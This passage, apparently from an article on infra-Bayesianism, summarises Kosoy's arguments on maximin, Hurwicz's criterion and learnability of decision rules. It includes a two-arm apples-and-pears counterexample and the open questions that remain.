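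A commenter objected that the argument shows that simplicity priors resemble or justify rules like Hurwicz's, not that maximin is fundamental. Kosoy replied that the argument was meant only to show that someone who already accepts Hurwicz's criterion can use maximin instead, losing little if the prior favours simplicity, and not to justify the criterion itself. Kosoy added that one reason to accept the criterion is that nobody can accuse it of a bias towards pessimism.

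Kosoy also suggested starting from a much wider family of rules. These rules must satisfy three conditions:

- Raising rewards never lowers an option's value.
- Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- Adding a constant to all rewards adds the same constant to the value.

According to Kosoy's notes, which omit some proofs, each such rule is equivalent to having several credal sets and valuing an option by its worst case in whichever set is best for it. The earlier proof then still works if the mixed set is replaced with the set that is best for the chosen option.

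This generality supports the commenter, because if nearly every reasonable rule reduces to maximin on some credal set, the reduction is no reason to prefer maximin to the others. Maximin is also a special case of Hurwicz's criterion, with t = 1, so one could equally well call Hurwicz's criterion more basic.

### Learnability as a test of decision rules

Kosoy has proposed a different way to single out maximin, which is to ask which decision rules allow an agent to learn. For maximin, a class of laws is learnable if an increasingly patient agent can bring its regret to zero under every law in the class. The same definition works for another rule if that rule supplies the values. Regret is then the highest value that any policy has under the law, minus the value of the agent's own policy. (Minimax regret is outside the test, because it doesn't value a policy by that policy's outcomes alone.)

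Maximin passes for laws with finitely many states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy states that Hurwicz's mixtures also pass. Any rule under which a policy's value never falls when its credal set grows apparently passes too. Maximax is the simplest example. A larger set gives nature more freedom, and if that never lowers the value, the agent can act as though nature will use the freedom to help. Kosoy finds these rules uninteresting because an agent that counts on nature's help doesn't need to guard against what it doesn't know.

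Adding two different maximin rules does not work in general. For example, an agent collects apples and pears, and values a policy by its worst case for apples plus its worst case for pears. One arm always gives 0.5 kg of each. The other arm follows one of two laws. Under the first, it always gives 0.2 kg of apples and 0.9 kg of pears. Under the second, an adversary chooses in each round between those amounts and 0.9 kg of apples and 0.2 kg of pears.

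| | First arm | Second arm |
|---|---|---|
| Value per round under the first law | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |
| Value per round under the second law | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

To do well under the first law, the agent must keep pulling the second arm as long as it gives 0.2 kg of apples and 0.9 kg of pears per round. Under the second law, the adversary can produce that sequence, which leaves the agent with 0.2 kg of apples per round. In a separate worst case, the adversary can hold pears to at most 0.5 kg per round. The policy is therefore worth at most 0.7 per round under the second law, while always pulling the first arm is worth 1, and this difference does not shrink however patient the agent is.

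With a single reward, an adversary can keep the agent on a bad arm only by giving it high rewards. Here, the worst case for apples ignores the pears that the adversary gives the agent, so the adversary can mislead the agent without any disadvantage to itself. Hurwicz's mixtures may avoid this problem because they apply the worst and the best case to the same reward. According to Kosoy, adding an arbitrary rule of the helpful-nature kind to a maximin rule can also make learning impossible.

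Kosoy leaves open whether any learnable rules exist apart from Hurwicz's mixtures and the rules that treat nature as helpful. The question is mainly about continuous rules, under which a small change in the credal set makes only a small change in value. Any others could provide new versions of infra-Bayesianism. If there are none, Kosoy thinks that would justify maximin in a new way, because the classic axioms for decision rules, such as Savage's, don't involve learning.

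Even then, the test would still allow every value of t from 0 to 1. Narrowing these to maximin alone would require the earlier reduction, which depends on a simple utility function and a moderate t. Both arguments remain forum posts, and nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the claims about simplicity priors, or an answer to the open problem.
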